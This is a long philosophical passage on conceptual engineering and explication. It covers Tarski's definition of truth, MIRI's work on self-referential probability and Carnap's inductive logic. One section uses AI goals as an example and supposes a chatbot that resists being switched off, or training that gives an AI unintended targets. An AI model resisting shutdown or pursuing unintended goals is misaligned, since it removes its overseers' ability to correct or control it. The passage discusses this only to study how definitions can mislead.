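Pinder judges a full replacement by restating the puzzle with the new concept and asking whether it still arises. Take the puzzle about dreams again. Some philosophers hold that the standards for "knowing" something vary with the conversation. On their concept of knowledge, each step of the argument is correct in some conversation, but the whole argument isn't valid in any single one. This could explain both the mistake and why people make it. Others count a belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. The puzzle may not arise on that concept, because eyesight can be reliable even if a dream could feel the same. But just adopting the concept doesn't explain why the argument seemed sound, so as a solution to the puzzle it changes the subject.

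Pinder adds that not every problem is a puzzle about a concept. Someone may want to understand the thing itself, such as whatever people call "knowledge", and must then show that the new concept still refers to it. Or they may want a good classification of a wider range of phenomena, in which case they are free to drop the old concept. For example, when astronomers found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they could not say whether it was a tenth planet, so they adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes both Eris and Pluto. They wanted to classify objects in space in a principled way, not to resolve a puzzle about the everyday idea of a planet. Pinder thinks the charge of changing the subject rarely applies to this kind of work.

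### When a revised concept keeps the topic

Strawson's objection has returned in conceptual engineering as the problem of topic continuity, which is the problem of when answers that use a revised concept of X still address questions about X. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, use the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. Suppose people have not been using "war" this way, and the philosopher persuades them to start. After an attack on a power grid, someone asks "Are we at war?" and is told "yes". It isn't obvious that this answers what they were asking.

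One proposal is that a revised concept is continuous with the old one if it serves the same function, which is how Brun interprets Carnap's similarity requirement. But people use the concept of war for many purposes. A government's lawyer may use it to decide whether an armed response is legal, an insurer to decide which claims to refuse, and a historian to divide the past into periods. The new definition could suit the lawyer and be useless to the historian. Under this proposal, we therefore need to know what someone is using the concept for before we can say clearly whether the new one is continuous with the old.

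Herman Cappelen proposed in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people can continue to talk about the same topic even though the extension of their word has changed, as long as the change stays within certain limits. This fits the way people argue, since two people who disagree about whether a cyberattack counts as war still seem to be disagreeing about war. Sarah Sawyer, who criticizes other parts of Cappelen's theory, makes a similar point about fish. People were still talking about fish after they stopped counting whales, and she thinks this is why excluding whales looks like a discovery, whereas Carnap had called it a change in a rule of language.

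Koch and colleagues note that Cappelen has no account of what a topic is. Someone who suspects that the new definition of "war" has changed the topic can't use his proposal to find out. Cappelen also claims that after a successful revision people can truly say "What a war is has changed". Derek Ball objects that all the interesting change seems to be in the language. For instance, the attack on the power grid did the same damage under either definition.

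A third proposal is to give up continuity when the new question is better. Chemists no longer ask how much phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) a piece of wood contains, and nobody complains that they changed the subject. In the example of war, the lawyer could ask directly when a state may use force in response to a cyberattack, without settling what "war" means. Koch and colleagues describe a supporting thought experiment by Jennifer Nado, who imagines learning that "marriage" can only ever refer to a partnership between a man and a woman, whatever people do with the word. She thinks reformers would still try to persuade others to classify same-sex couples with heterosexual ones.

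This freedom has limits. Frank Jackson pointed out that someone could define a belief as any information-carrying state that makes people say things like "I believe that snow is white". It would follow that beliefs exist, but this wouldn't interest anyone who had doubted it. A new question is better only if answering it helps with something people wanted from the old one. Function is therefore the most useful of the three tests, even for someone who is happy to change the topic.

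### Does this system have goals?

Suppose an alignment researcher worries, like Soares, that training may give an AI system internal targets that nobody intended, so she asks whether the system has goals. A colleague suggests defining a system's goal as whatever its training rewarded. This definition is exact and easy to apply, but it fails Pinder's test. It rules out any difference between a system's goal and what its training rewarded, so the researcher can no longer state the mismatch she fears. Strawson's objection is correct in this case, because the new definition leaves the system as dangerous as before.

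An alignment researcher might say that a system has a goal if it reliably brings about some result from many starting points and despite obstacles. She can then state her worry that the result might be one nobody intended. The definition also applies to a thermostat, which many people would deny has goals. That matters little here, because she wants to predict what AI systems will do, not to describe the ordinary concept. It would matter to someone who asked whether the system really wants anything, or whether it deserves blame. The definition doesn't answer those questions, and a researcher who uses it should not claim that it does.

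For the answer to bear on her worry, she has to say what she is afraid of, for instance that the system will resist being switched off, and connect the definition to that behaviour. If the system meets the definition, that is a reason for alarm only if systems that meet it tend to resist. Thermostats meet it and don't resist, so the definition would need further conditions. If the system doesn't meet the definition, that is reassuring only if any system that would resist does meet it, which is harder to show. A chatbot might resist being switched off because it is imitating robots from the fiction in its training data, even though it doesn't reliably pursue any particular result. Saying that it has no goals would then be true by the definition but dangerously misleading.

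She could test the definition on people, animals and chess programs and find that it predicts their behaviour well. Schroeder and Preston's doubt about matching would still apply, because success in familiar cases may be weak evidence about an unfamiliar kind of system. She needs evidence from systems similar to the one she is asking about, or an argument that holds for systems of any design. When she reports a negative result, she should write that the system did not reliably bring about any one outcome in her tests. If she writes that it has no goals, many readers will take "goals" in the everyday sense and conclude more than she has shown.

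## Tarski's definition of truth as a successful explication

Carnap cited Alfred Tarski's definition, published in Polish in 1933, as an example of an exact concept of truth. Logicians needed such a definition because Kurt Gödel and others had proved theorems about which sentences are true in which mathematical structures, although nobody had defined "true" in terms that mathematicians accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), Tarski held that such theorems had no clear content without a definition. Many philosophers also distrusted the word "true". *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (Field, 1972) describes a common view in the early 1930s that truth had no place in a scientific conception of the world, and quotes Karl Popper, who wrote that he no longer hesitated to speak of truth after Tarski's teaching.

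### The liar paradox

The distrust had a good reason. Suppose a language has a truth predicate for its own sentences, a word "true" that obeys an obvious rule: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Suppose also that speakers can name sentences, and that they use "c" to name the sentence "c is not true". A contradiction follows in three steps. Tarski took this version of the liar paradox from Jan Łukasiewicz, one of his teachers.

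1. By the rule, "c is not true" is true if and only if c is not true.
2. The sentence "c is not true" is c.
3. So c is true if and only if c is not true.

In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so speakers of this language could prove that 7 is even. To block the argument, we have to give up the truth predicate, the rule, the names or ordinary logic. Giving up the names doesn't help much, because Gödel had found a way to refer to sentences using only arithmetic. Tarski gave up the idea that a language contains its own truth predicate.

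### What Tarski required of a definition

Tarski first narrowed the explicandum to the truth of sentences in a given formal language, setting aside true beliefs, true propositions and even the true sentences of Polish. The definition belongs in a different language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* calls this the metalanguage and the language under discussion the object language. The metalanguage must be able to express everything the object language can, and it also needs some set theory and names for the object language's sentences.

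He then stated what would count as success. A definition must be formally correct, which means roughly that it has the form "x is true if and only if ..." and that no word about meaning, such as "true" or "denotes", appears after "if and only if". It must also be materially adequate. Tarski called his test for this Convention T. If the object language were a tidied-up piece of German and the metalanguage were English, anyone who accepted the definition would have to be able to prove from it that

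"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white,

and to prove a similar statement for every other sentence of the language. They would also have to be able to prove that nothing except a sentence is true.

A definition that passes this test applies to exactly the sentences that are true in the ordinary sense. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true by the definition if and only if snow is white, and it is true in the ordinary sense under the same condition. The same argument works for any other sentence. Tarski could set this test without already having a definition of truth because he used a separate statement for each sentence.

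For a language with finitely many sentences, a definition of truth can list the true ones, and Tarski gave such a definition. Most languages have infinitely many sentences, so a definition has to follow how people build long sentences from short ones.

### A definition for a small language

Here is a language for talking about the eight planets. It has two names, e for Earth and s for Saturn, and one predicate, R, for "has rings". It also has ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and ∀x for "every planet x is such that". The simplest formulas are Re, Rs and Rx. If F and G are formulas, so are ¬F, (F ∧ G) and ∀xF. A formula is a sentence if every x in it falls under a ∀x.

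The obvious plan is to define the truth of a long sentence in terms of the truth of its parts. This works for "not" and "and" but fails for ∀xRx, because its part Rx is neither true nor false until someone says which planet x is. Tarski therefore first defined a different relation, satisfaction, which holds between a formula and a choice of objects for its variables. This language has only one variable, so a choice is just a planet. For any planet p:

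1. p satisfies Re if and only if Earth has rings.
2. p satisfies Rs if and only if Saturn has rings.
3. p satisfies Rx if and only if p has rings.
4. p satisfies ¬F if and only if p does not satisfy F.
5. p satisfies (F ∧ G) if and only if p satisfies F and p satisfies G.
6. p satisfies ∀xF if and only if every planet satisfies F.

A sentence is true if and only if every planet satisfies it.

Take the sentence (Rs ∧ ¬∀xRx) and let p be Venus. By clause 5, Venus satisfies the sentence if and only if it satisfies both Rs and ¬∀xRx. By clause 2, it satisfies Rs if and only if Saturn has rings. By clauses 4, 6 and 3, it satisfies ¬∀xRx if and only if not every planet has rings. Venus itself made no difference, so the same holds for every planet, and we get

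"(Rs ∧ ¬∀xRx)" is true if and only if Saturn has rings and not every planet has rings.

Convention T requires this, and the proof used no astronomy. But to find out that the sentence is true, we have to look at Saturn and then at a planet without rings, such as Earth.

The clauses are not yet formally correct, because "satisfies" appears on both sides of clauses 4 to 6. Tarski used set theory to remove it from the right-hand side. In one modern version, p satisfies F if and only if some relation between planets and formulas obeys all six clauses and holds between p and F. The planet language can't describe relations between planets and formulas, so the metalanguage has to be stronger.

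The liar paradox doesn't arise here, because the planet language has no word for "true". In English we can write "this sentence is not a true sentence of the planet language". That sentence is correct, because it is in English and so isn't a sentence of the planet language.

### The undefinability theorem

In 1933 Tarski could not make his method work for one very expressive language, which he called the language of the general theory of classes. He wondered whether his method was at fault or whether no method could succeed. Convention T let him state the question exactly, and he proved that a definition can pass its test only if the metalanguage has stronger mathematics than the object language.

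In its modern form, the theorem is about any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. No formula Tr(x) in the theory's own language is such that, for every sentence S, the theory proves "Tr(n) if and only if S", where n is a code number for S. The proof rebuilds the liar out of arithmetic:

1. Give every formula a code number, as Gödel did. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers.
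2. Let d(n) be the code number of the sentence we get by taking formula number n and writing the numeral for n in place of its variable. Finding d(n) is a mechanical calculation, so we can express it in arithmetic.
3. Suppose there is a formula Tr(x) that passes the test. Then ¬Tr(d(x)) is also a formula, and it has some code number k.
4. Write the numeral for k in place of x, and call the resulting sentence G. So G is ¬Tr(d(k)). By step 2, d(k) is the code number of G itself, so the theory proves "G if and only if not Tr(d(k))".
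5. Convention T requires the theory to prove "G if and only if Tr(d(k))". The two results contradict each other.

In a 1935 postscript, Tarski accepted stronger mathematics in the metalanguage, which let him define truth for the language where he had previously been unable to. But the stronger metalanguage can't define its own truth either. The same limit applies to set theory, which most mathematicians treat as the standard for a correct proof. They can't define truth for set theory within set theory, so they usually define it informally in English. Azriel Levy showed that set theory can define truth for its own sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though no single definition of this kind covers all its sentences.

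### Why it counts as a success

Philosophers admire Tarski's work in large part for the order in which he did it. He published a test that others could apply, then a definition that passed it, and then a proof that in certain cases no definition could. Without the test, he could not have shown that truth is indefinable for the general theory of classes, only that he had failed to find a definition. In the blog post *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes finds it unsurprising that Tarski's definitions met conditions he had written himself. She doesn't think this makes the definitions ad hoc, because the conditions presumably captured the core of the informal concepts, and she counts such precise conditions among the strengths of his work.

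However, truth is an unusually easy concept to write a test for. Convention T supplies one test case for every sentence of the language, and almost nobody disputes the answers. A researcher who wants to define "goal" for AI systems has no rule that generates undisputed cases, and she cares most about the disputed ones.

The definition also does well on Carnap's criteria. It is exact, agrees with ordinary judgements about the sentences it covers, and settles cases those judgements left unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the liar sentence, for example, may turn out after the explication not to be a well-formed sentence. Dutilh Novaes points out that fruitfulness, which Carnap added, was not among Tarski's own conditions.

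Tarski's 1933 definition was fruitful, since truth became a central concept of model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make which sentences true. For example, "for every x there is a y such that x + y = 0" is true in the integers but false in the natural numbers, which have no negatives. The 1933 definition does not quite cover this case, because it assumes that every sentence has one fixed meaning. Until the late 1940s Tarski avoided calling a sentence true in a structure and used a roundabout definition instead. He and Robert Vaught published a direct definition of truth in a structure in 1956. Tarski also found a second way to define truth for elementary algebra over the real numbers, with a procedure for deciding whether any statement in it is true.

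### Field: truth without reference

Field agreed that Tarski's results were extremely important but denied that they had made truth respectable to someone who doubted all talk of meaning. He objected to clauses such as 1 and 2 above, which deal with the names one at a time. Whoever wrote them already knew that s stands for Saturn, and the definition doesn't explain why it does. If astronomers add a name for Neptune, the language needs a new definition.

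Field compared this with valence, the number that represents how a chemical element combines with others. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have defined valence with a list assigning +1 to potassium, −2 to sulphur, and so on. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained what about the atoms gives each element its number, which chemists found out early in the twentieth century. Field wanted a similar explanation of how names come to refer to things and predicates to apply to them. He preferred to keep the phrase "what the name denotes" in the definition, so that readers could see that Tarski had reduced truth to other semantic concepts without explaining those concepts.

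The gap is harmless for model theory, as Field said, because model theorists want to know how the truth of a sentence depends on what its words stand for. But it matters to someone asking whether a state inside a language model is a true belief about Paris. She first has to know what would make the state about Paris, and Tarski's definition takes that for granted.

### Kripke: a language with its own truth predicate

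English has one word "true", which its speakers apply to English sentences. Saul Kripke argued in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) that a hierarchy of languages misdescribes how people use the word. In his example, John Dean says that everything Richard Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. In a hierarchy, each man's "false" would have to belong to a higher level than the other's, which is impossible. Yet if Nixon once made a plainly true remark about Watergate, Dean's statement is false and there is no paradox.

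Kripke gave a single language its own truth predicate by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. Ordinary facts first settle the sentences that don't contain "true". Since "snow is white" is true, "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true at the next stage, and a sentence that calls that sentence true becomes true at the stage after. Kripke proved that this process eventually reaches a point where further stages settle no new sentences. At that point, S and "'S' is true" always have the same status. Neither the liar sentence nor "this sentence is true" ever gets a truth value.

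The liar sentence has no truth value and is therefore not true, but within the language, the claim that it is not true has no truth value either. Making that claim requires a metalanguage, and Kripke admitted that he had not entirely eliminated Tarski's hierarchy.

### Etchemendy: logical consequence

In 1936 Tarski used the same tools to define when a sentence follows logically from others. Logicians had assumed that a sentence follows exactly when one can derive it by the accepted rules. Tarski objected that in some theories one can prove that 0 has a property, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but cannot prove that every number has it, even though this plainly follows. He proposed that a sentence X follows from a set of sentences K if every interpretation of the non-logical words that makes all of K true also makes X true. For example, "Something has rings" follows from "Saturn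 has rings" because any interpretation of "Saturn" and "has rings" that makes the second sentence true also makes the first true.

The definition depends on which words count as logical, and Tarski admitted that he had no general account of this. If every word were logical, there would be nothing to reinterpret, and any true sentence would follow from any other.

John Etchemendy's *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990) contains a deeper criticism. The sentence "there are at least two things" can be expressed using only "not", "every" and "is identical to", all of which most logicians count as logical words. If "every" always means every thing there is, no reinterpretation can make the sentence false, so it counts as a truth of logic just because the world contains two things. Logicians now let the range of "every" vary, and a range with one member makes the sentence false. Etchemendy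 replied that the definition still gives the right answers only if there are enough objects to interpret the words with. In a finite universe, the claim that there are no more than a certain number of things would become a truth of logic. He concluded that even where Tarski's definition selects the right arguments, it does not explain what makes them valid. Defenders can answer that they have a separate argument that it selects the right ones for standard first-order logic.

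Tarski's test for a definition of logical consequence was weaker than Convention T, which had fixed the extension of "true" completely. It required that when a sentence X follows from a set of sentences K, replacing the non-logical words throughout with others never makes every sentence in K true and X false. Tarski knew that some invalid arguments also meet this condition, so the test left room for a dispute that is still going on. He also thought the everyday concept of consequence was vague and that perhaps no precise definition could match all its uses.

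### Probabilities instead of truth values

Tarski's hierarchy is awkward for an AI system that has to reason about its own reasoning. MIRI's researchers considered a system that builds a successor and must first establish that the successor's conclusions will be true. In general, a system working within a formal theory can prove the soundness only of weaker theories, so each successor would have to rely on a weaker theory than its predecessor did.

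Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way round this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They were dissatisfied with theories that leave the liar sentence undefined, because one can't test within the language whether a sentence is undefined, and many sentences worth having would be undefined too. They proposed giving each sentence a probability instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

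Soares goes through the argument in *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*. Let P be a function that assigns a number to every sentence. P is coherent if it comes from spreading probability over the structures of model theory, so that P(S) is the total probability of the structures in which S is true. Now add to the language a symbol for P, so that sentences can be about their own probabilities. Ideally, for any sentence S and any fractions a and b,

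a < P(S) < b if and only if P(a < P('S') < b) = 1,

where 'S' is a code number for S. In other words, P would give probability 1 to exactly the correct statements of this kind about itself. No coherent P can do this. By Gödel's technique there is a sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the principle gives probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then "P('G') < 1" has probability 1, and the principle in the other direction makes P(G) less than 1.

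The paper keeps only one direction, and calls this the reflection principle:

if a < P(S) < b, then P(a < P('S') < b) = 1.

Consider a sentence H equivalent to "P('H') < 0.4". If P(H) were below 0.4, then H would have probability 1, and if P(H) were above 0.4, then H would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) is exactly 0.4. This value causes no contradiction, because for every open interval around 0.4, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('H') lies in that interval, but it assigns only probability 0.4 to the statement that P('H') is below 0.4.

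The weaker principle has a drawback, which G illustrates. P(G) can't be below 1, for the same reason as before, so it is 1. But G is equivalent to "P('G') < 1", so P gives probability 1 to a false statement about itself. The error is nonzero but smaller than any fraction one can name.

The main theorem is that some coherent P obeys the reflection principle. Each coherent P determines a list of all the correct statements that a probability it assigns lies between two fractions, and the list determines a collection of all the coherent functions that give probability 1 to everything on it. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, to show that some P belongs to its own collection. Soares admitted that he did not understand this part. The theorem shows that such a P exists but gives no way to compute it, and P enters the language as a new symbol, so this is not a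 definition by Tarski's standard of formal correctness.

The group used the reflection principle much as Tarski used Convention T, except that they revised it as they went. They spent a week at a workshop proving that one version after another could not work. They had a good reason to weaken the condition, since the stronger one led to a contradiction, and they ended up with a theorem about the weaker one.

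### What became of the result

The paper already pointed out that a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the reflection principle. Researchers hoped that P might give this statement a smaller positive probability, which they could then raise step by step. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* rules out a natural version of this plan by showing that if P obeys the reflection principle, it must give probability zero to the combined claim that P is coherent and that a corresponding principle holds inside the language.

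A second problem concerns trust between successive systems. In an endless line of agents, each can press a button or leave it to the next. Each agent trusts its successor's reasoning, concludes that someone will press the button later, and does nothing, so nobody ever presses it. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a related theorem. If each theory in an endless series proves the soundness of the next, all of them are true only in abnormal structures, which contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. "Someone eventually presses the button" can be true in such a structure even though no agent with an ordinary number presses it. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's logic also has this problem, so it did not provide the trust in successors that MIRI had wanted.

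The idea proved more useful in game theory. It led to the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a randomised program will produce a given output with more than a given probability. The program can itself consult the oracle. If it queries the oracle about its own output and does the opposite of the answer, the oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such oracles to describe agents that can each reason about the others without having to be more powerful than them. If all the agents choose their actions by Thompson sampling, they end up close to an equilibrium, where none could gain much by acting differently.

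Philosophers have also worked on self-referential probability. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore adapts Kripke's construction to it and accepts that some probabilities have no sharp value.

In logical induction, Soares's favourite example of deconfusion, MIRI's researchers stopped requiring the probabilities to be right all at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that keeps refining its probabilities, including those it gives to statements about itself. Unlike the P of 2013, the algorithm is computable. Given a series of sentences like H, each equivalent to the claim that the algorithm's current probability for that sentence is below 0.4, the algorithm assigns them probabilities that approach 0.4 as it runs.

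## Carnap's inductive logic and what went wrong with it

Carnap worked from 1942 until his death in 1970 on explicating the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. He had no test like Tarski's, who could check a definition of truth against every sentence of a language. Most people agree that a long run of white swans makes it more likely that the next swan is white, but there is no undisputed figure for how much more likely.

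### What Carnap wanted to measure

In *Inductive Logic and Science*, Carnap (1953) described the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis as "partial deducibility". It is 1 if the hypothesis follows from the evidence, 0 if the evidence rules the hypothesis out, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster says that the probability of rain tomorrow, given certain weather records, is 1/5. On Carnap's view, this is a claim about how two statements are logically related. Tomorrow's weather can't refute it, because nobody can observe rain of probability 1/5. The claim is still useful in practice, since someone with only those records would be unreasonable to bet on rain at odds higher than 1 to 4.

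Carnap expected inductive logic to measure how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis a scientist already has, but not to produce new hypotheses. He thought that scientists find those by intuition and luck, and that no fixed rules could replace either. He compared inductive logic to a good map, which helps a tourist who must still choose where to go.

### A language with four individuals

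The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, another supplement to its article on Carnap, explains the construction with a tiny language that has four names, a, b, c and d, and one predicate, B. If the names stand for four balls and B means "is blue", a state-description specifies whether each ball is blue, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 state-descriptions. The probability of any other sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the state-descriptions in which it is true, so Carnap only had to divide a total of 1 among the 16 to define a measure for the whole language.

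Besides the usual laws of probability, he put two conditions on the division. Regularity requires every state-description to have a probability above zero, so that nobody excludes a possibility before looking. Symmetry requires that swapping the balls' names leave the probabilities unchanged. "Only a is blue" must be as probable as "only d is blue", because there is no logical reason to treat one ball differently from another. Carnap grouped together the state-descriptions with the same number of blue balls, joined those in each group with "or", and called the result a structure-description. Here there are five structure-descriptions, one for each number of blue balls from zero to four.

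Symmetry doesn't determine how much probability each of the five groups should have. In the appendix to *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap took the simplest option: he gave each group 1/5 and divided it equally among the group's state-descriptions. He called this measure c*.

| Blue balls | Number of state-descriptions | Probability of each under c* | Probability of each if all 16 are equal |
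|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

Suppose we find that a and b are blue and want the probability that c is blue too. Four state-descriptions fit the evidence: all four balls are blue (1/5), only d is not (1/20), only c is not (1/20), or neither c nor d is (1/30). These add up to 1/3. The first two, in which c is blue, add up to 1/4. The probability that c is blue, given the evidence, is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4.

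If all 16 state-descriptions are equally probable, the same calculation gives 2/16 divided by 4/16, or 1/2, which was also the probability before we looked at any ball. Someone who used this measure would never learn from experience. Someone who used c* would, because it gives more probability to each of the state-descriptions in which the balls are alike. Carnap regarded this as a logical replacement for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform. But both measures satisfy regularity and symmetry, so those conditions don't favour learning. c* favours it because Carnap chose to weight the structures equally.

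### The lambda-continuum

Two years later, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap described an infinite family of measures. Suppose that there are k kinds of thing, that we have observed s individuals, and that s_i of them were of kind i. The probability that the next individual is of kind i is

(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ (lambda) is a number that we have to choose. We can think of λ as a number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the k kinds and added to the real ones. With two kinds, blue and not blue, and two blue balls observed, the probability that the next ball is blue depends on λ as follows.

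| λ | Probability that the next ball is blue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 3/4 |
| 8 | 3/5 |
| Infinite | 1/2 |

At λ = 0 the probability equals the observed frequency, so drawing one blue ball makes us certain that the next will be blue. If λ is infinite, observations never change the probability. The measure c* has λ = k. For any finite λ the probability approaches the observed frequency as the sample grows, so the choice of λ matters most when evidence is scarce, which is also when people most need guidance.

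In 1952 Carnap compared choosing λ to choosing a saw or a car, which its owner replaces after finding a better one. He later preferred to choose on principle. Maher reports in *Explication of Inductive Probability* (2010) that Carnap, in his last system, tried different values on various examples and concluded that λ should be 1 or 2.

Maher argues for λ = 2. Suppose that each ball has the same unknown chance of being blue, and that we consider every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After we draw s balls, all blue, the probability that the next is blue is (s + 1)/(s + 2), which is Carnap's formula with λ = 2. But considering every chance equally likely is also a choice. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1, which gives λ = 1.

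### Laws with probability zero

Under c*, "all n balls are blue" is one of n + 1 structure-descriptions, so its initial probability is 1/(n + 1). After s balls have been observed, all of them blue, this rises to (s + 1)/(n + 1). If there are a million balls and the first 999 are blue, the probability that the next one is blue is 1,000/1,001, but the probability that they all are is only about one in a thousand. Carnap defined probabilities for infinitely many individuals as the limit as n grows. In that limit, the law that all balls are blue has initial probability zero, and the claim that at least one is not blue has probability one. No finite number of blue balls can change this.

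Carnap knew this when he published the book. He replied that to confirm a law is to confirm its next instance. On this view, a biologist who calls "all ravens are black" well confirmed means that the next raven will very probably be black. This is enough for predicting the next raven but not for learning whether white ravens exist, because "all ravens are black" and "all but one in a million ravens are black" lead to almost the same prediction. Carnap had also started from the way scientists speak of evidence for whole theories, such as quantum theory, and his reply replaces that idea with confirmation of the next instance.

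In 1966 Jaakko Hintikka showed how to give laws a positive probability, though his method requires choosing another parameter. Maher accepts the criticism as legitimate but calls the defect correctable, because Hintikka and others found ways around it and Carnap planned to work on it.

### Dependence on the language

Suppose we add the word "round" to the language of the balls. There are now four kinds of ball: blue and round, blue and not round, and so on. If we again give every structure-description the same probability, the probability that the third ball is blue after two blue ones drops from 3/4 to 2/3, even though we have learned nothing about the shape of any ball.

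In 1950 Carnap accepted that degree of confirmation is relative to a language, as he thought all concepts of meaning and truth were. But a scientist who asks how strongly the data support a hypothesis doesn't expect the answer to change when a colleague adds an irrelevant word to the language.

Maher replies that Carnap's last system no longer has this defect. In it, γ_i (gamma), the initial probability of kind i, replaces 1/k, and neither λ nor the γ for "blue" changes when someone adds words for shape. Carnap proposed to set γ by geometry. If colours are represented as points in a cube whose axes measure red, green and blue, and the region for "red" fills a twentieth of the cube, then γ for red is 1/20. A different map of the colours would generally give a different number. Maher expects any natural map to agree well enough with people's vague judgements of how probable a colour is, and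 advises choosing another map if one doesn't. But then the judgements determine the number, and the geometry adds little support to it.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman found a problem that better parameters can't solve. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. "Bleen" is the reverse. Suppose that people examined 98 emeralds before t, all of them green, and will first examine the next one after t. With λ = 2 and two kinds, green and not green, the probability that the next emerald is green is 99/100. But all 98 emeralds were also grue. Someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" can use the same formula to conclude, with probability 99/100, that the next emerald will be grue, and therefore blue.

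Carnap answered that the basic properties must all belong to one modality, meaning a type of property such as colour or shape. Grue mixes colour with time, so it isn't eligible. He admitted that the idea of a modality needed further clarification. Maher thinks that readers of good will can nearly always tell what Carnap meant, and points out that the definition of the measure never uses the word "modality", so any vagueness in the word doesn't make the measure vague. This is a fair defence of the measure's exactness, but it also shows that absurd predictions are kept out by an informal instruction about which words to start from, which is outside the formal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point more sympathetically, treating grue as a practical problem about choosing concepts that everyone faces, not only Carnap.

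### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam's objection appeared in 1963, in the same volume as Strawson's. He considered individuals in a fixed order, like the positions in a sequence, and set two conditions for an adequate measure. First, if the sequence follows any pattern that a computer could generate, the probability the measure assigns to the correct next item should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, the measure should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam proved that no measure meets both conditions.

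Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a simple version of the proof. Take any computable measure and build a sequence of balls against it:

1. Compute the probability that the first ball is blue. If it is above 1/2, make the ball some other colour. Otherwise, make it blue.
2. Compute the probability that the next ball is blue, given the colours so far, and choose its colour by the same rule.
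3. Repeat step 2 forever.

A computer can generate this sequence, because it can compute the measure. Yet the colour that comes next never has a probability above 1/2.

Under c* the successive probabilities of blue are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, so the procedure makes the balls alternate between blue and not blue, starting with blue. A child would notice this pattern, but someone using c* never could, because c* is symmetric, which means that only the number of blue balls matters, not their order. A more sophisticated measure can predict the alternation, but the procedure then generates another sequence that this measure fails to predict.

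Carnap replied that his published systems assumed no order among individuals. For ordered individuals, he would consider only laws of finite span, in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Alternation is such a law, but Putnam's own example, that the prime-numbered positions are red, is not, and Carnap said no physicist would take it seriously. Putnam thought that scientists could establish even this law with their existing methods, and that a reconstruction of those methods should therefore allow for it. Carnap's restriction is sensible for physics, but it excludes some patterns that people can recognise.

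Putnam also claimed that an ordinary scientific method does better. Scientists propose hypotheses and accept the earliest one that fits all the data so far, and if anyone ever proposes the true one, they will eventually settle on it. Carnap conceded that the order in which people propose hypotheses might matter. Sterkenburg argues that the comparison is unfair to Carnap. Putnam's method works only for hypotheses that someone proposes, and someone who uses probabilities can also add new hypotheses as they are proposed. If we fix in advance a computable procedure for proposing hypotheses, the diagonal argument applies to Putnam's method as well. The argument therefore rules out a single best method of any kind, and Carnap's measures are not especially vulnerable to it.

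### More and more measures

Carnap kept adding to the measures he considered adequate. After the continuum, he developed systems that used distances between properties to model reasoning by analogy, where seeing an orange ball might make a red one more likely than a blue one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he was moving towards the subjective Bayesian view, on which any assignment that obeys the laws of probability is acceptable. His student Richard Jeffrey adopted that view fully. Carnap continued to require symmetry, but only of initial measures, before anyone has evidence.

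French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, defends this history by comparing Carnap to an engineer who looks for a good enough design when nobody can find the best one. Carnap wrote in 1966 that the rules of inductive logic are tentative and that better ones may replace them. Sznajder (2018), in *Inductive Logic as Explication*, notes that Carnap insisted his basic view of probability had never changed. On her reading, inductive logic mainly lays down conceptual possibilities rather than discovering existing logical relations.

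These defences fit the later work better than the original plan. In 1950 Carnap described his task as narrowing down the measures and "finally selecting one of them". If λ is left open, two people who have seen the same two blue balls can disagree about the probability that the next ball is blue, one saying 5/6 and the other 3/5, without either making a mistake. The evidence and the hypothesis alone then don't determine the degree of support, whereas they would if support were partial deducibility.

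### What others built on the work

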